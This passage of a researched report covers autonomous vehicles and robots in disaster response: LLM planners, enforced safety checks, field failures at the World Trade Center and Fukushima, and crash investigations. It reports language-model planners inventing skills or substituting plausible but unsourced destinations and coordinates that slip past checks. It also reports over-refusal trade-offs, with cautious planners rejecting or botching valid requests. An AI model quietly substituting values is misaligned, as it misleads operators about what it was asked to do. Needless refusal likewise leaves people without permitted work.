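One remedy for false alarms is to ignore brief ones. *LSRE* (2025) describes a risk detector that wrongly flagged 8.29 per cent of camera frames during 30 minutes of normal simulated driving. Smoothing its output over time lowered this to 0.98 per cent. However, smoothing does not remove persistent false alarms, such as one caused by an unusual but harmless building that stays in view.

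The base rate of unfamiliar scenes rises in a disaster. If 1 scene in 10 is unfamiliar, about 68 per cent of the example detector's alarms are right. Engineers who set the threshold for normal days might therefore make the detector too insensitive for a flood. A weather warning that arrives in time could be a reason to lower the threshold.

### Cautious driving and narrower limits

An alarm that is correct 2 per cent of the time can still be worth acting on if the response does little harm. The example detector raises about 53 false alarms for each real one, so responding to every alarm is worthwhile if the harm avoided in the real case is more than 53 times the harm caused by responding to a false alarm. Slowing from 30 mph to 25 mph would probably meet this condition for a van that might otherwise enter deep water. Stopping suddenly on a motorway might not, because each unnecessary stop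 could cause a crash.

Current end-to-end models do not reliably stop or wait on their own when a situation is new. In *Fail2Drive*, they tended to carry on along the lane instead. Engineers can add safeguards outside the model. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) describes a layer that checks and adjusts a learned planner's path before the vehicle follows it. Over 220 simulated routes, the layer lowered collisions from 8.19 to 5.62 per kilometre, which is still far too many for a real road.

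In the same work, the researchers made the vehicle more cautious on 36 of the routes by removing the part of the software that favours making progress. Collisions fell from 3.18 to 0.79 per kilometre, but the vehicle completed only 15 routes instead of 22. A delivery company might accept that on an ordinary day, but when a van is carrying water to a shelter, failing to arrive also causes harm.

Manufacturers can also narrow the operational design domain so that the vehicle meets fewer unfamiliar scenes. Such limits are hard to enforce, and a van that is not allowed to operate in smoke or floods is of little use to an emergency coordinator. Tighter limits also make the base-rate problem worse. If they reduce unfamiliar scenes from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, only about 0.2 per cent of the example detector's alarms will be correct. The fleet would be safer, but the staff who review its alarms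 would almost never see a real one and might stop taking them seriously.

### Broader training data

The other main response is to train models on a wider range of conditions. *Generative AI for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025) argues that collecting real data cannot cover every rare event, and that generated images and scenarios could fill some of the gaps. *OpenLongTail* offers modest support for this. Its software takes video from a single front camera, such as a dashcam, and generates the side and rear views that a driving model needs. Training with generated views eliminated collisions, as did training with real ones, though on the same 18 or so scenes.

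To teach a model to recover from its own errors, which it does not learn from generated images, Gao and colleagues used DAgger. In this method, the model drives in a simulator and a teacher program supplies the right action for each position the model reaches. They started with openpilot's lane-keeping model, which was not designed for sharp turns, and retrained 5 per cent of its parameters. The original model passed 19 per cent of turns in the training simulator. Training on recorded drives raised this to 51 per cent, and DAgger raised it to 76 per cent. In two simulators not used for training, the pass rate rose overall from 11 to 56 per cent in one and from 3 to 47 per cent in the other.

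A more targeted attempt was less successful. The researchers pushed the vehicle off course during turns and trained the model on data from the return to course. The model then recovered from 23 of 27 pushes, compared with 14 for a model trained for equally long without this data. But in all three simulators, it did no better on turns it drove without being pushed.

A good result in one simulator may not carry over to another. Five of the models in the turning test had a "home" simulator, on which their developers had trained them or reported results. These models passed an average of 64 per cent of turns in their home simulator and 36 per cent in the other two. A manufacturer that trained its van on simulated floods would need to test it on floods from a different simulator, and preferably in real water too.

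## Experiments with faulty requests and language-model planners

A faulty request can send a van to the wrong school even if the van drives well. A coordinator might type or say, "Take 40 crates of water to the school by the river, it's urgent." Developers increasingly use a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, to turn such requests into instructions for a robot or vehicle.

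### From a sentence to a command

*LLM-Enabled UAV Dispatch* (Han, Quan and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain of stages for drones, in which software splits a mission into tasks, assigns each task to a drone, plans routes, sets a schedule and monitors the flight. For the van, the chain would start with a goal, which is to deliver 40 crates to a particular school with high priority. The plan might be to load at the depot, drive to the school and wait for someone to unload. The command is what the driving software can execute, such as "navigate to" followed by a latitude and longitude. Han and colleagues see a role for language models in interpreting the request, but leave specialised software to guarantee that the result is physically possible.

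The named place may be ambiguous. *SG-CoT* (2026) separates ambiguity in the surroundings from ambiguity in the wording. A request for "the cup" is clear in a room with one cup, but not in a room with several or none. Similarly, "the school by the river" is clear only in a town with exactly one such school.

Large errors in coordinates are easier to notice than small ones. One degree of latitude is about 111 kilometres, so a wrong digit before the decimal point puts the school in another region. An error of 3 in the third decimal place moves it by about 330 metres, perhaps to the other side of the river.

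Reports also go out of date, for instance when a shelter moves after the coordinator last heard from it. Orders can conflict if a second coordinator redirects the van to a hospital without cancelling the trip to the school. *CIRRA* (2026) deals with a household version of this problem, in which a robot receives a new instruction while still carrying out an earlier one. Even a clear, accurate and current request may be unsafe if the only road is under water.

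A small detail in a request can change how a robot uses its sensors. *HEROIC* (2026) describes a simulated search team of air and ground robots that uses the target's stated height to work out how far away a camera can recognise it. The distance is 122 metres for a church but 4 to 8 metres for a buried victim, so a wrong height in the mission brief would make a working camera search from the wrong distance. People can also supply false information deliberately. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which manipulated inputs made language-model robots perform markedly worse.

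### Knowing the rules and enforcing them

In *Physical Agentic AI*, Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when faults like these reach a robot. In their simulated missions, a drone searched for a victim and a small wheeled rover then drove to the victim's position. The language model GPT-5.4 mini wrote the plans from a short list of skills: the drone could take off, search, report coordinates and land, and the rover could navigate and stop.

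Twelve of the 20 scenarios were ordinary and eight contained a fault. In four of the eight, a robot was unavailable. In two, the requested destination was outside the operating area, a square 16 metres across. In the last two, the drone's search went wrong, once because its position report was corrupted and once because it missed the victim.

The researchers ran every scenario in four versions. In the first, the model received no list of skills. In the second, it received the list and the limits of the operating area. The third added the mission rules, for example that the drone must find the victim before the rover leaves. In the fourth, the model had the same information as in the third, but a conventional program called the Robot Orchestrator checked each step just before a robot acted on it. The orchestrator confirms that the skill exists, the destination is valid and matches the request,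 the step is next in the approved sequence, the robot is ready, and any value the step needs has arrived. If a plan fails the initial check, the model may rewrite it once.

| | No skill list | Skill list | Skill list and rules | Skill list, rules and enforced checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned steps that match a real skill | 51% | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Faulty steps sent to a robot | 53% | 23% | 23% | 0% |
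| Fault scenarios blocked | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Average planning time | 1.4 s | 1.2 s | 2.2 s | 3.0 s |

The skill list eliminated most invented actions, but telling the model the rules did not reduce the faulty steps that reached the robots. The 23 per cent figure fits better as a share of all planned steps, about 11 of 47, than as a share of faulty steps, which is how the paper describes it, because without enforcement the system sent out all eight faulty steps. Six of these moved a robot. Robots marked as unavailable still received commands, and a rover with an out-of-range destination kept driving until the mission's 300-second limit.

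A second set of 20 scenarios used a humanoid robot that loads objects onto a four-legged one, with software in place of the hardware. The researchers ran identical plans through the system with and without enforcement, so differences between plans can't explain the improvement. Enforcement reduced faulty dispatches from 9 of 35 steps to none. The researchers also ran two successful demonstrations on real robots, which is too few to estimate reliability.

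One request in this set was to carry a red cube to a "rooftop helipad", which was not on the robots' list of places. Without a skill list, the model invented a skill. With the list, it chose a real skill but kept the impossible destination. With the full information, it replaced the helipad with "dropoff", a valid place that was not in the request. The extra information made the error harder to detect. The equivalent mistake for the van would be to go to a school's main building when the coordinator had asked for an annexe that was missing from the van's map. The orchestrator blocks such substitutions by comparing the destination in the plan with the one in the request.

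### How a corrupted coordinate becomes a plausible one

Substitution also causes the cascade in the corrupted-position scenario. The drone finds the victim, but a fault replaces the coordinates in its report with NaN ("not a number"). Although the system flags the value as unusable, the model infers an approximate position from the surrounding text. Because that position is an ordinary pair of numbers, it passes a check for a real skill and a valid format. The system then commands the rover to drive to a place where no sensor has located anyone.

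The planner sent the bad command, but the rover may never have followed it. In two of the eight fault scenarios, the navigation software rejected malformed goals, so nothing moved. Liu and colleagues do not say which two, but their description of the other six suggests that these were the scenarios in which the drone's search went wrong.

With enforced checks, the model's plan contains only the word "victim" instead of coordinates, and the orchestrator looks up the position when the rover is due to leave. If it finds no finite coordinates, the rover stays where it is. This check needs careful programming because, in most programming languages, testing whether NaN is less than or greater than any number returns "false". A rule that rejects coordinates below −6 or above 10 therefore lets NaN through, while a rule that accepts only coordinates from −6 to 10 stops it.

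The orchestrator would not catch a wrong but plausible value. If the drone reported the victim three metres from the true position but still inside the operating area, every check would pass. Liu and colleagues chose the faults and wrote the rules, so blocking all eight faults shows that the checks work as designed, but not that they would stop a fault nobody had anticipated. According to the paper, the checks cover only constraints that someone has written down.

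### Longer plans

The rover missions needed only a few steps, but disaster response often needs longer chains of data processing, in which one program's output becomes the next one's input. *DisasterBench* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 14 language models could plan 233 tasks using 26 software tools, including programs that predict flood depth or detect objects in fog. A plan counted as correct only if every tool, input and link matched a reference plan, so the scoring probably marked some workable alternatives as wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored highest, at 73.39 per cent, using a method that compares several partial plans before continuing.

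Gemini was almost perfect on one-step tasks but got only about 53 to 61 per cent of four-step tasks right. If it had a 98 per cent chance of getting each step right, and errors were independent, it would get 0.98⁴, or about 92 per cent, of four-step tasks right. The actual drop was much larger, which suggests that connecting the steps causes additional errors.

Chen and colleagues recorded where each failed plan first departed from the reference, to separate root errors from their consequences. Across four of the five planning methods, the first error was a wrong tool in 50 to 58 per cent of failures and a wrong input in roughly 30 per cent. For example, a planner might choose the low-light detector for a foggy scene. Every later step would then work from the detector's poor output, so correcting those steps would achieve little.

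A model can also choose the right tools but give them the wrong inputs. When DeepSeek-V3.2 had to write out its reasoning before giving a plan, its score fell from 57.94 to 36.05 per cent, and input errors rose from about a third of its failures to three-quarters. The researchers traced this to a conflict between free-form reasoning and the strict format of the plan. Requiring the van's planner to write out its reasoning first could therefore make its commands less accurate, depending on the model.

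*GeoDisaster* (Hasan, Verma and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the van's problem. In 600 of its 2,921 tasks, a program has to work out routes through flooded areas from satellite images, flood outlines and road maps. Across all kinds of task, GPT-5.5 working alone gave the right answer 61.99 per cent of the time, although its tool calls matched the reference in only 20.93 per cent of cases. A coordinated team of four agents, built on a much smaller model, scored 22.93 per cent before special training and 90.11 per cent after it. Each agent had to return a specified kind of output with supporting evidence, and the training rewarded it for doing so at every step.

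The comparison favours the trained team because it was trained on tasks from the same benchmark. GPT-5.5 also graded the answers, including its own. The overall score combines results on flood routes, deforestation and building damage, so it doesn't measure how often a van would receive a safe route.

Both benchmarks test whether software can select and combine the right information, which the van's dispatch system would also need to do. Neither involves a vehicle, so they can't show whether the van would survive a bad plan. A satellite image may also be hours old, so the benchmark could mark a route as correct even though it would be under water by the time the van got there.

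### Checking numbers and sources

The simplest protection is a range check. If the van serves an area 20 kilometres across, a range check rejects a school 111 kilometres away but accepts one that is 330 metres from its true position. A plausibility check can catch the smaller error if the coordinator supplies both an address and a coordinate. The software measures the distance between them and asks for clarification when it exceeds, say, 100 metres. This doesn't help if the software calculated the coordinate from the address, because both would then contain the same mistake.

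Software can also store the source and time of each value. *Trust Before Autonomy* (Angelidis, Evangelatos and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every claim in a satellite analysis should carry its image identifiers, dates, tools and settings, so that an analyst can repeat the work. For the van, a record might be "depth 10 cm, bridge gauge, 14:05", which would let the planner reject the reading once it was too old. Requiring a source for every destination would also have exposed the rover's invented position, since no sensor had produced it.

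Reports from people are often useful even when unreliable. *Spatial Language Likelihood Grounding Network for Bayesian Fusion of Human-Robot Observations* (2025) describes 150 simulated searches in which a robot could combine its sensor readings with verbal reports from someone watching security cameras. With its sensors alone, the robot needed a limit of 8,300 steps to find every target, about twice the limit it needed with the reports. The software treated each report as evidence that shifted the probabilities, so a mistaken report could not determine them by itself.

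Suppose that one underpass in ten is flooded, and that residents report flooding at 80 per cent of flooded underpasses and 10 per cent of dry ones. After one report, the chance of a flood is:

(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.47, or 47 per cent

That is enough to send the van another way, but a coordinator might want a second source before closing the road to ambulances. In *Structured AI Decision-Making in Disaster Management*, Dcruz, Zolotas and colleagues (2025) built a program that assesses images and text from disasters and can gather more data at each stage before it decides. Collecting more data takes time, and during a flood the situation may change in the meantime.

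### Confirmation by a person

Another remedy is to have a person approve the plan before any vehicle moves. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue*, measured the effect of this approval step with a system called LLM-CRF. The system turns an operator's spoken words and map markings into a program for three simulated drones, which map obstacles, search for survivors and relay communications. Ten operators tried four methods at ten simulated disaster sites, for 400 trials in total.

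| Method | Successful missions | Survivors found | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator writes the program by hand | 87% | 93.1% | 1,295 s |
| Language model without rescue knowledge | 11% | 68.5% | 393 s |
| LLM-CRF without confirmation | 62% | 79.8% | 387 s |
| LLM-CRF with confirmation | 94% | 94.8% | 463 s |

Confirmation added 76 seconds, increasing the time by about a fifth, and reduced failures from 38 to 6 in 100 trials. The seven-point advantage over manual programming is less certain than this reduction, given only 100 trials per method, and few emergency coordinators would write the code themselves anyway. Whether approving plans is tiring is also unclear, because the paper's results table shows a lower workload score with confirmation (28.3 out of 100, against 42.8 without), but its text describes an increase.

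Half of the 38 failures without confirmation happened when drones flew into wind zones that appeared during the mission. Operators could help because they had information the planner lacked, such as a weather alert that led them to rule out part of the area. A coordinator reviewing the van's route would add a lot if they knew that the railway underpass floods, but probably much less if they saw only the planner's own map and summary.

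The delay may matter less for a van than for a drone, because a van can usually wait at the depot without draining its battery. But a drone can fly over floodwater that would trap a van, so whoever approves the van's route needs better information about the ground. One person approving plans for a whole fleet would also have less time for each plan than these operators had with three drones.

### Asking and refusing

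A system can save people's time by asking only about doubtful requests, if it can tell which ones are doubtful. Most of the evidence comes from household robots. *Cognitive Multi-Agent Search and Rescue* (2026) describes the use of language instructions with teams of rescue robots as still largely unexplored.

Sobczak, Keleşoğlu and Nowak (2026), in *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning*, wrote 206 requests for a robot in a simulated flat. Some were ambiguous ("Go to the chair"), some named an object that was not there, and others were contradictory, such as a request for a refrigerator in a bedroom. A language model scores each request for these three problems from 0 to 1, and a formula combines the scores:

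risk = 0.3 × ambiguity + 0.4 × missing object + 0.3 × contradiction

The robot acts if the risk is 0.3 or less, asks a question if it is above 0.3 but no more than 0.7, and refuses if it is higher. The formula alone could understate a severe problem when only one score is high. For example, a clearly worded request for a piano that does not exist might score 0.9 for a missing object and 0 for the rest, giving a risk of 0.36, so the robot would ask a question instead of refusing. The researchers therefore added a separate limit for each score. This request exceeds the missing-object limit of 0.8, so the robot refuses it.

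The system asked for clarification on 87.8 per cent of ambiguous requests, compared with 58.5 per cent for a similar planner without the risk scores. However, it planned only 42.6 per cent of valid multi-step requests correctly, compared with 65.6 per cent for the other planner. Sobczak and colleagues attribute this difference to caution. Of the 61 valid multi-step requests, the planner without risk scores accepted 48 and planned 40 correctly, while the system with them accepted 44 and planned 26 correctly. Accepting four fewer requests cannot explain the loss of 14 correct plans, so there appears to be another cause too.

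Obi and colleagues' SafeGate has a better balance. Its language model lists the hazards in a household request, and fixed rules then determine whether the system accepts the request, asks a question or refuses. The table compares SafeGate with four other systems on 83 safe and 100 unsafe tasks. SELP and RoboGuard check requests against constraints and cannot ask questions.

| System | Safe tasks accepted | Unsafe tasks accepted |
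|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o alone | 51.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 12.0% | 0% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26.0% |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39.0% |

GPT-4o on its own asked a question on 48 per cent of the safe tasks. If a coordinator made 100 safe delivery requests and each question took a minute to answer, GPT-4o's questions would take 48 minutes, compared with about five for SafeGate's. But SafeGate asked a question on only 28.3 per cent of the ambiguous tasks, while GPT-4o did so on 91.3 per cent. SafeGate may save some of that time by failing to ask when it should.

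The way a system asks also affects the delay. *CIRRA* offers a short list of answers limited to what the robot can do and the places it knows. "Riverside Primary or Bridge Street School?" is more likely to get a usable answer than "Which school?" *PARAssist* (2026), which reviews earlier work on service robots, includes a method for detecting that a question is needed. The method lists the same objects in a different order and checks whether the model's chosen action changes. If reversing the order of the two schools changed the van's destination, the model would have been guessing.

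A planner also needs to be allowed to decline a request. *OntoPlan* (2026) tested planners on ten impossible requests. Two planners that could not ask questions mostly produced plans that were misdirected or could not run, while the OntoPlan planner usually asked for clarification. Ten requests are too few to estimate these rates reliably.

Models that are better at solving tasks are not necessarily better at rejecting unsolvable ones. Angelidis and colleagues reviewed 12 benchmarks for software agents that analyse maps and satellite data, and found that only three included unanswerable tasks. In one of those three, the model that did best on solvable tasks, Claude Sonnet 4, rejected 17 per cent of the unsolvable ones, while o4-mini rejected 90 per cent. Letting a model retry does not solve this problem. In another benchmark, two rounds of retries raised Claude 4.5 Sonnet's correct answers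 from 40 to 64.5 per cent, but also raised its wrong answers from about 16 to 26 per cent, because it answered questions it had previously left unanswered.

Angelidis and colleagues defend abstention by arguing that "a declined request costs minutes, a confident wrong map can cost lives". That holds if an analyst can take over the map. If nobody else can bring water to the shelter, refusing the van's delivery could also lead to deaths.

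A request that was safe at the depot may also become unsafe on the way. *LEASH* (2026) therefore checks a robot's task before planning, each action before it starts, and again just before a critical step such as releasing an object. SafeGate keeps checking its safety conditions during the task and, if one fails, halts the robot and blocks every later action. Halting is usually a sensible default for a kitchen robot, but a van under a bridge in rising water may need to reverse out instead.

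## Ground robots in disasters and field trials

A robot with a sound plan can still throw a track or lose its radio link. *How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) combined ten studies covering 15 models of unmanned ground vehicle (UGV) in military or rescue use. One study covered the search of the World Trade Center ruins in 2001, another followed 13 robots in regular use for two years, and the other eight were field tests at Fort Leonard Wood, a US Army base. On average, the robots ran for 6 to 20 hours between failures. One test recorded 35 failures in 32 days.

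The term "UGV" covers remote-controlled robots as well as autonomous ground vehicles. Of the four common causes of failure in the ten studies, short radio range and too little bandwidth for video matter most to a robot with a remote driver. The other two, unstable control systems and bodies designed for a narrow range of conditions, could disable an autonomous vehicle just as easily.

### Time between failures

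More detailed figures are available for a group of robots from three manufacturers. *Reliability analysis of mobile robots* (Carlson and Murphy, 2003) covered the first two years, and *Follow-up analysis of mobile robot failures* (Carlson, Murphy and Nelson, 2004) added a third year.

| | Two years of data | Three years of data |
|---|---|---|
| Robots | 13 | 15 |
| Mean time between failures | 8 hours | 24 hours |
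| Availability (share of time fit for use) | Under 50% | 54% |
| Failures from the control system | 29% | 32%, the largest share |
| Failures from the mechanical platform | 42% among field robots | Second-largest share |

A control system failure can be a computer that crashes or an operator's console that freezes, not just a bad decision by autonomous software.

If failures occur at a constant rate, the chance of completing a shift of *t* hours without a failure is e^(−t/M), where M is the mean time between failures. For a 12-hour shift, that chance is 22 per cent if M is 8 hours and 61 per cent if M is 24 hours. But Carlson and colleagues warn that the intervals between failures varied too widely for their averages to predict future failures.

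With an availability of 54 per cent, a rescue team with two robots would have at least one working 79 per cent of the time, and a team with three would have at least one working 90 per cent of the time. This assumes that the robots break down independently, which is doubtful if they all work in the same dust. Better reliability is possible but expensive. *Mission Reliability Estimation for Repairable Robot Teams* (Stancliff, Dolan and Trebi-Ollenu, 2005) contrasts field robots with NASA's planetary rovers, which are very reliable but cost far more.

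The main cause of failure differed between studies. In one of the ten, effectors, the parts that move a robot or its tools, caused half the failures, while in another the control system caused 54 per cent. People also caused failures. Carlson (2004) classified 44 examples in *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field* and found more slips, in which an operator attempts the right action but does it badly, than mistakes, in which the operator chooses the wrong action. Human error accounted for more than half of robot failures at real disasters up to 2013.

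In two of the studies that Carlson used, technicians could repair about two-thirds of the failures in the field, but this helps only if somebody can reach the robot. In another study, 94 per cent of failures stopped the robot's task until the repair was finished.

These robots are more than 20 years old, and newer ones may well last longer. An autonomous delivery van also has a much more mature chassis than an experimental tracked robot. The figures are better evidence of how much a robot's surroundings affect its reliability than of how often a modern vehicle will break down.

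### The World Trade Center

The World Trade Center response was the first time rescuers used robots to search a collapsed building. *Trial by Fire* (Murphy, 2004) covers 11 to 21 September 2001, when rescuers called out robots eight times and used them four times. The robots searched eight voids in the rubble, for an average of less than seven minutes at a time. They found human remains but no survivors. People drove all the robots remotely, so the operation did not test autonomous driving.

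Most of the robots were about the size of a shoebox and received power and commands through a cable. On the night of 18 September, a team took two of them to a void under the remains of the south tower. Each failed after about six and a half minutes of searching. The operators fetched a spare robot from a convention centre four miles away and used its parts to repair both. Elsewhere, a metal rod jammed one robot's track, and another robot's rubber track came off, probably because heat from the fires below had softened it.

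An operator also had to pull on the robot's cable about once a minute to keep it from tangling. One cable caught on steel reinforcing bars and trapped the robot until rescue workers could go in.

Radio control was also unreliable. The only radio-controlled robot used in the rubble during those ten days, the 15-kilogram Solem, had 100 seconds of intermittent signal during a seven-minute run, then lost contact completely on its way out, about ten metres from the entrance. The team pulled on its safety rope, but the rope broke and they never recovered the robot. Fire Engineering's *THE USE OF ROBOTS AS A SEARCH TOOL* attributes the radio interference to the large amount of metal in the debris.

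An autonomous robot would not have needed a constant signal, but it would have struggled to locate itself. Satellite signals could not reliably penetrate the rubble, and the rough ground quickly made the Solem's track-based distance readings useless. Paper filled many of the voids, and robots sank into it. On average, something blocked the camera for 18 per cent of each run. Murphy concluded in 2004 that autonomous control was unrealistic for the time being, and added that rescue workers did not trust it.

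Human drivers had trouble interpreting the scene too. A robot's camera recorded three sets of remains in one void, but rescuers watching the video at the site identified only one. Firefighters in Florida noticed the other two when they later reviewed the tape. Murphy led one of the robot teams, so her judgement that the robots "performed well overall" is not independent, but she reports these failures in detail.

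### Fukushima Daiichi

In March 2011, a tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Radiation kept people out of much of the site. *Remote-Controlled Technology and Robot Technology for Accident Response and Decommissioning of Fukushima* (Asama, 2021; first published in Japanese in 2014) reports that more than 30 kinds of robotic technology were used there, nearly all of it under remote control.

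One of the robots, Quince, was a tracked machine that could climb stairs. Japanese researchers had built it for other disasters. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the robot could not receive radio signals inside the reactor buildings, so its developers gave it a communications cable. They also tested its electrical parts with gamma rays and simplified its controls for inexperienced operators. Nagatani, Kiribayashi and Okada report that operators from the plant's owner, TEPCO, trained in a laboratory before the robot arrived on 20 June 2011.

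Four days later, Quince failed in its first mission, which was to sample contaminated water in a basement and install a water gauge. In July, it successfully surveyed the third floor of the Unit 2 building. On 20 October, it climbed to the fifth floor and completed its survey there, but its cable snagged on the way down and it stopped on the third floor. It was the only ground robot lost at the plant in the first year. Modern Power Systems reports that Quince had measured 40 millisieverts an hour on the third floor. At that rate, anyone who went to free the robot would have received 50 millisieverts, Japan's normal annual limit for nuclear workers, in 75 minutes.

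The cable solved the radio problem but created another way to lose the robot. *Deployment of Robotics to stabilize the accident at Fukushima Daiichi NPS* (Arahata, 2016), a presentation by a TEPCO engineer, reports that a robot needed several hundred metres of cable to reach a top floor. The next two Quince robots could wind in their cables automatically and carried a backup radio. IEEE Spectrum's *Fukushima Robot Operator Writes Tell-All Blog* describes another precaution, in which one robot acts as a radio relay so that a second can go further or get help if it is stuck.

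Conditions were worse inside the reactor containment vessels. In February 2017, TEPCO sent a five-kilogram robot called the Scorpion into the vessel at Unit 2. World Nuclear News' *Robot surveys Fukushima Daiichi containment vessel* reports that one of its tracks jammed about three metres short of the area it was meant to inspect. TEPCO disconnected the cable and left the robot there. An earlier cleaning robot had left the vessel before finishing its work, which Inquirer's *Robot probes show Japan reactor cleanup worse than expected* (2017) attributes to faults that radiation had probably caused.

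Asama (2024), in *Remote Technology for Accident Response and Decommissioning of Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power*, reports a gamma-ray test that gives some idea of how long electronics might last there. Four cameras of the same model failed at doses between 141 and 224 grays. The Scorpion measured about 210 sieverts an hour, which for gamma rays is about 210 grays an hour. At that rate, cameras like those in the test would have lasted between 40 and 64 minutes. A robot that carried four of them as backups for each other could have lost them all within 25 minutes of the first failure, another example of a common-cause failure.

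Asama lists communication failures, operator errors and radiation damage as the direct causes of robot losses at Fukushima. He adds that many of the robots were prototypes and that nobody knew in advance what conditions inside the plant would be like. The robots had little autonomy, so the absence of bad autonomous decisions from his list doesn't show that autonomous robots would have decided well.

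By June 2013, some vehicles at the plant were driving themselves, though people still drove the robots that climbed through the buildings. Tracked dump trucks carried radioactive debris along a route of about one kilometre, and driverless forklifts carried it onwards. The vehicles used satellite positioning and laser guidance. Remote operators had already cleared about 20,000 cubic metres of debris from the grounds, so the trucks followed a fixed route over prepared ground.

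### Autonomous driving off road and underground

In October 2005, DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, held a 211-kilometre desert race for vehicles with nobody on board and no remote driver. No vehicle had finished the previous year's race. According to StrategyPage's *Armor* (2005), 22 per cent of the entrants finished this time, 35 per cent dropped out with mechanical problems and 27 per cent dropped out because of sensors, control equipment or similar systems. The article describes the remaining 16 per cent as mechanical failures too, apparently by mistake, so mechanical problems stopped between 35 and 51 per cent of the entrants, more than sensor and control failures did.

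In the desert, vehicles had open sky and a route that DARPA supplied as a list of satellite coordinates. Robots in its later Subterranean Challenge had neither. In the final, held in a former limestone mine in Kentucky in September 2021, teams of robots had an hour to find objects such as backpacks and heated dummies in dark passages, some filled with smoke. One person supervised each team's robots from outside. Rock blocked the radio signals, so robots dropped relays behind them and explored on their own beyond the last one.

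A team scored a point for each object whose position it reported to within five metres. Without satellite signals, a robot's position estimate drifts. If its estimated heading is wrong by one degree from the start, an object 300 metres along a straight tunnel will appear about 5.2 metres from its true position, too far to score. Lidar can correct drift by matching the shape of the walls, but a long smooth tunnel has as few distinctive features to match as Gadd's straight road. Dust also adds false readings to the scan. If the estimate drifts far enough, the robot's map may show one passage as two, and its planner may then send it to explore a passage it has already searched.

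Lost radio links also affected planning. A robot that found an object beyond the last relay had to decide whether to go back and report it or keep exploring and risk falling into a hole before it could report the find.

The two best teams, CERBERUS and CSIRO Data61, each scored 23 points out of 40. This is good evidence that robots can explore underground without a continuous radio link. However, the score does not show why a team missed an object. A robot may have failed to recognise it, reported it six metres from its true position or fallen over before reaching it, and each problem would need a different fix.

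### What a few deployments can show

By 2013, ground, air and water robots had been sent to disasters and well-known local incidents in 37 recorded deployments. In seven, the robots went unused or could not reach the area of interest. The other 30 count as successes, but by a generous measure that includes the World Trade Center deployment, where tracks broke and the Solem robot was lost.

Failure rates from so few missions are very uncertain. Quince got stuck and was lost on its sixth mission, a loss rate of 17 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from less than 1 per cent to 64 per cent. That interval is valid only if the missions were alike, and the sixth involved a climb to the fifth floor with a long cable. Nobody can repeat the disaster with a different robot to find out whether the robot or the building caused the failure.

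A research vehicle that does similar work year after year can provide much better statistics. Thierauf and Scheutz's *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems* examines reports from about 450 dives, totaling roughly 5,400 hours, by the autonomous underwater vehicle Sentry. Two language models sorted the reports, and the researchers settled the cases where the models disagreed. Mechanical and electrical failures were again the most common kind. The deep sea is too different from a flooded town for Sentry's failure rates to apply to the van, but a fleet operator could keep the same kind of record.

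A single deployment can still reveal a hazard that nobody had listed. After the Solem's rope broke, operators switched to steel cable, a change an engineer can justify without a failure rate.

NIST, the American standards institute, develops standard tests of what emergency robots can do. A manufacturer can repeat these tests on a prepared course often enough to measure a success rate, but the rate applies only to the obstacles on that course. Murphy judged the voids at the World Trade Center far more demanding than NIST's course of the time, even though they were in some ways easier than ordinary rubble. She says in Robotics 24/7's *Champlain Towers Collapse Demonstrates Need for Disaster-Response Robots, Says Expert* that researchers may call a robot perfect for search and rescue when "it would fail in real-world conditions".

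Experience at one disaster may not help much at the next. CRASAR's *The Legacy of 9/11 for Disaster Robotics*, a post by an American rescue-robot centre, recommends robots the size of pipe inspection machines for finding survivors in rubble, rather than the larger PackBots used at Fukushima. But when a small tracked robot went into damaged houses twice after a 2005 mudslide at La Conchita, California, it failed within four minutes both times because of mud and thick carpet. Japan developed robots for nuclear disasters after an accident in 1999, but *Emergency response by robots to Fukushima‐Daiichi accident* (Kawatsuma, Fukushima and Okada, 2012) reports that these could not work when the 2011 accident happened.

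Operators can rehearse in an almost identical building and still meet conditions that the rehearsal did not include. Before the first robots entered the damaged reactor buildings at Fukushima, TEPCO's operators trained for weeks and practised the mission in the undamaged Unit 5. On 17 April 2011, they drove PackBots into Units 3 and 1 and took the readings they needed. The next day, they tried the same mission in Unit 2, where steam from hot water in the basement was still trapped. It fogged the window in front of the robot's camera, and the operators had to abandon the mission.

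## Crash investigations: Uber in Tempe and Cruise in San Francisco

Engineers who study disaster robots often know that a machine failed but not what its software calculated at the time. Autonomous cars log their sensor readings and plans many times a second, so investigators can reconstruct a crash almost step by step. They have done this in detail for two crashes. In March 2018, an experimental Uber car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. In October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco, then dragged her along the street.

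### Tempe: changing labels

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's driving system was travelling at about 45 mph on a road with street lighting. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat as a safety operator, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph and killed her. The main account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency.

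Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later. Uber's software predicted an object's path from its tracking history, which was the series of its earlier positions, and from a goal that depended on its label. The software normally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would continue along it, but an object labelled "other" had no goal and was treated as stationary. Whenever the label changed, the software treated the object as new and ignored its tracking history, which showed how it was actually moving.

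| Time before impact | Label | Predicted path | Braking needed to stop in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | Not in the car's way | 2 m/s² |
| 5.2 s | Other | Stationary | 2 m/s² |
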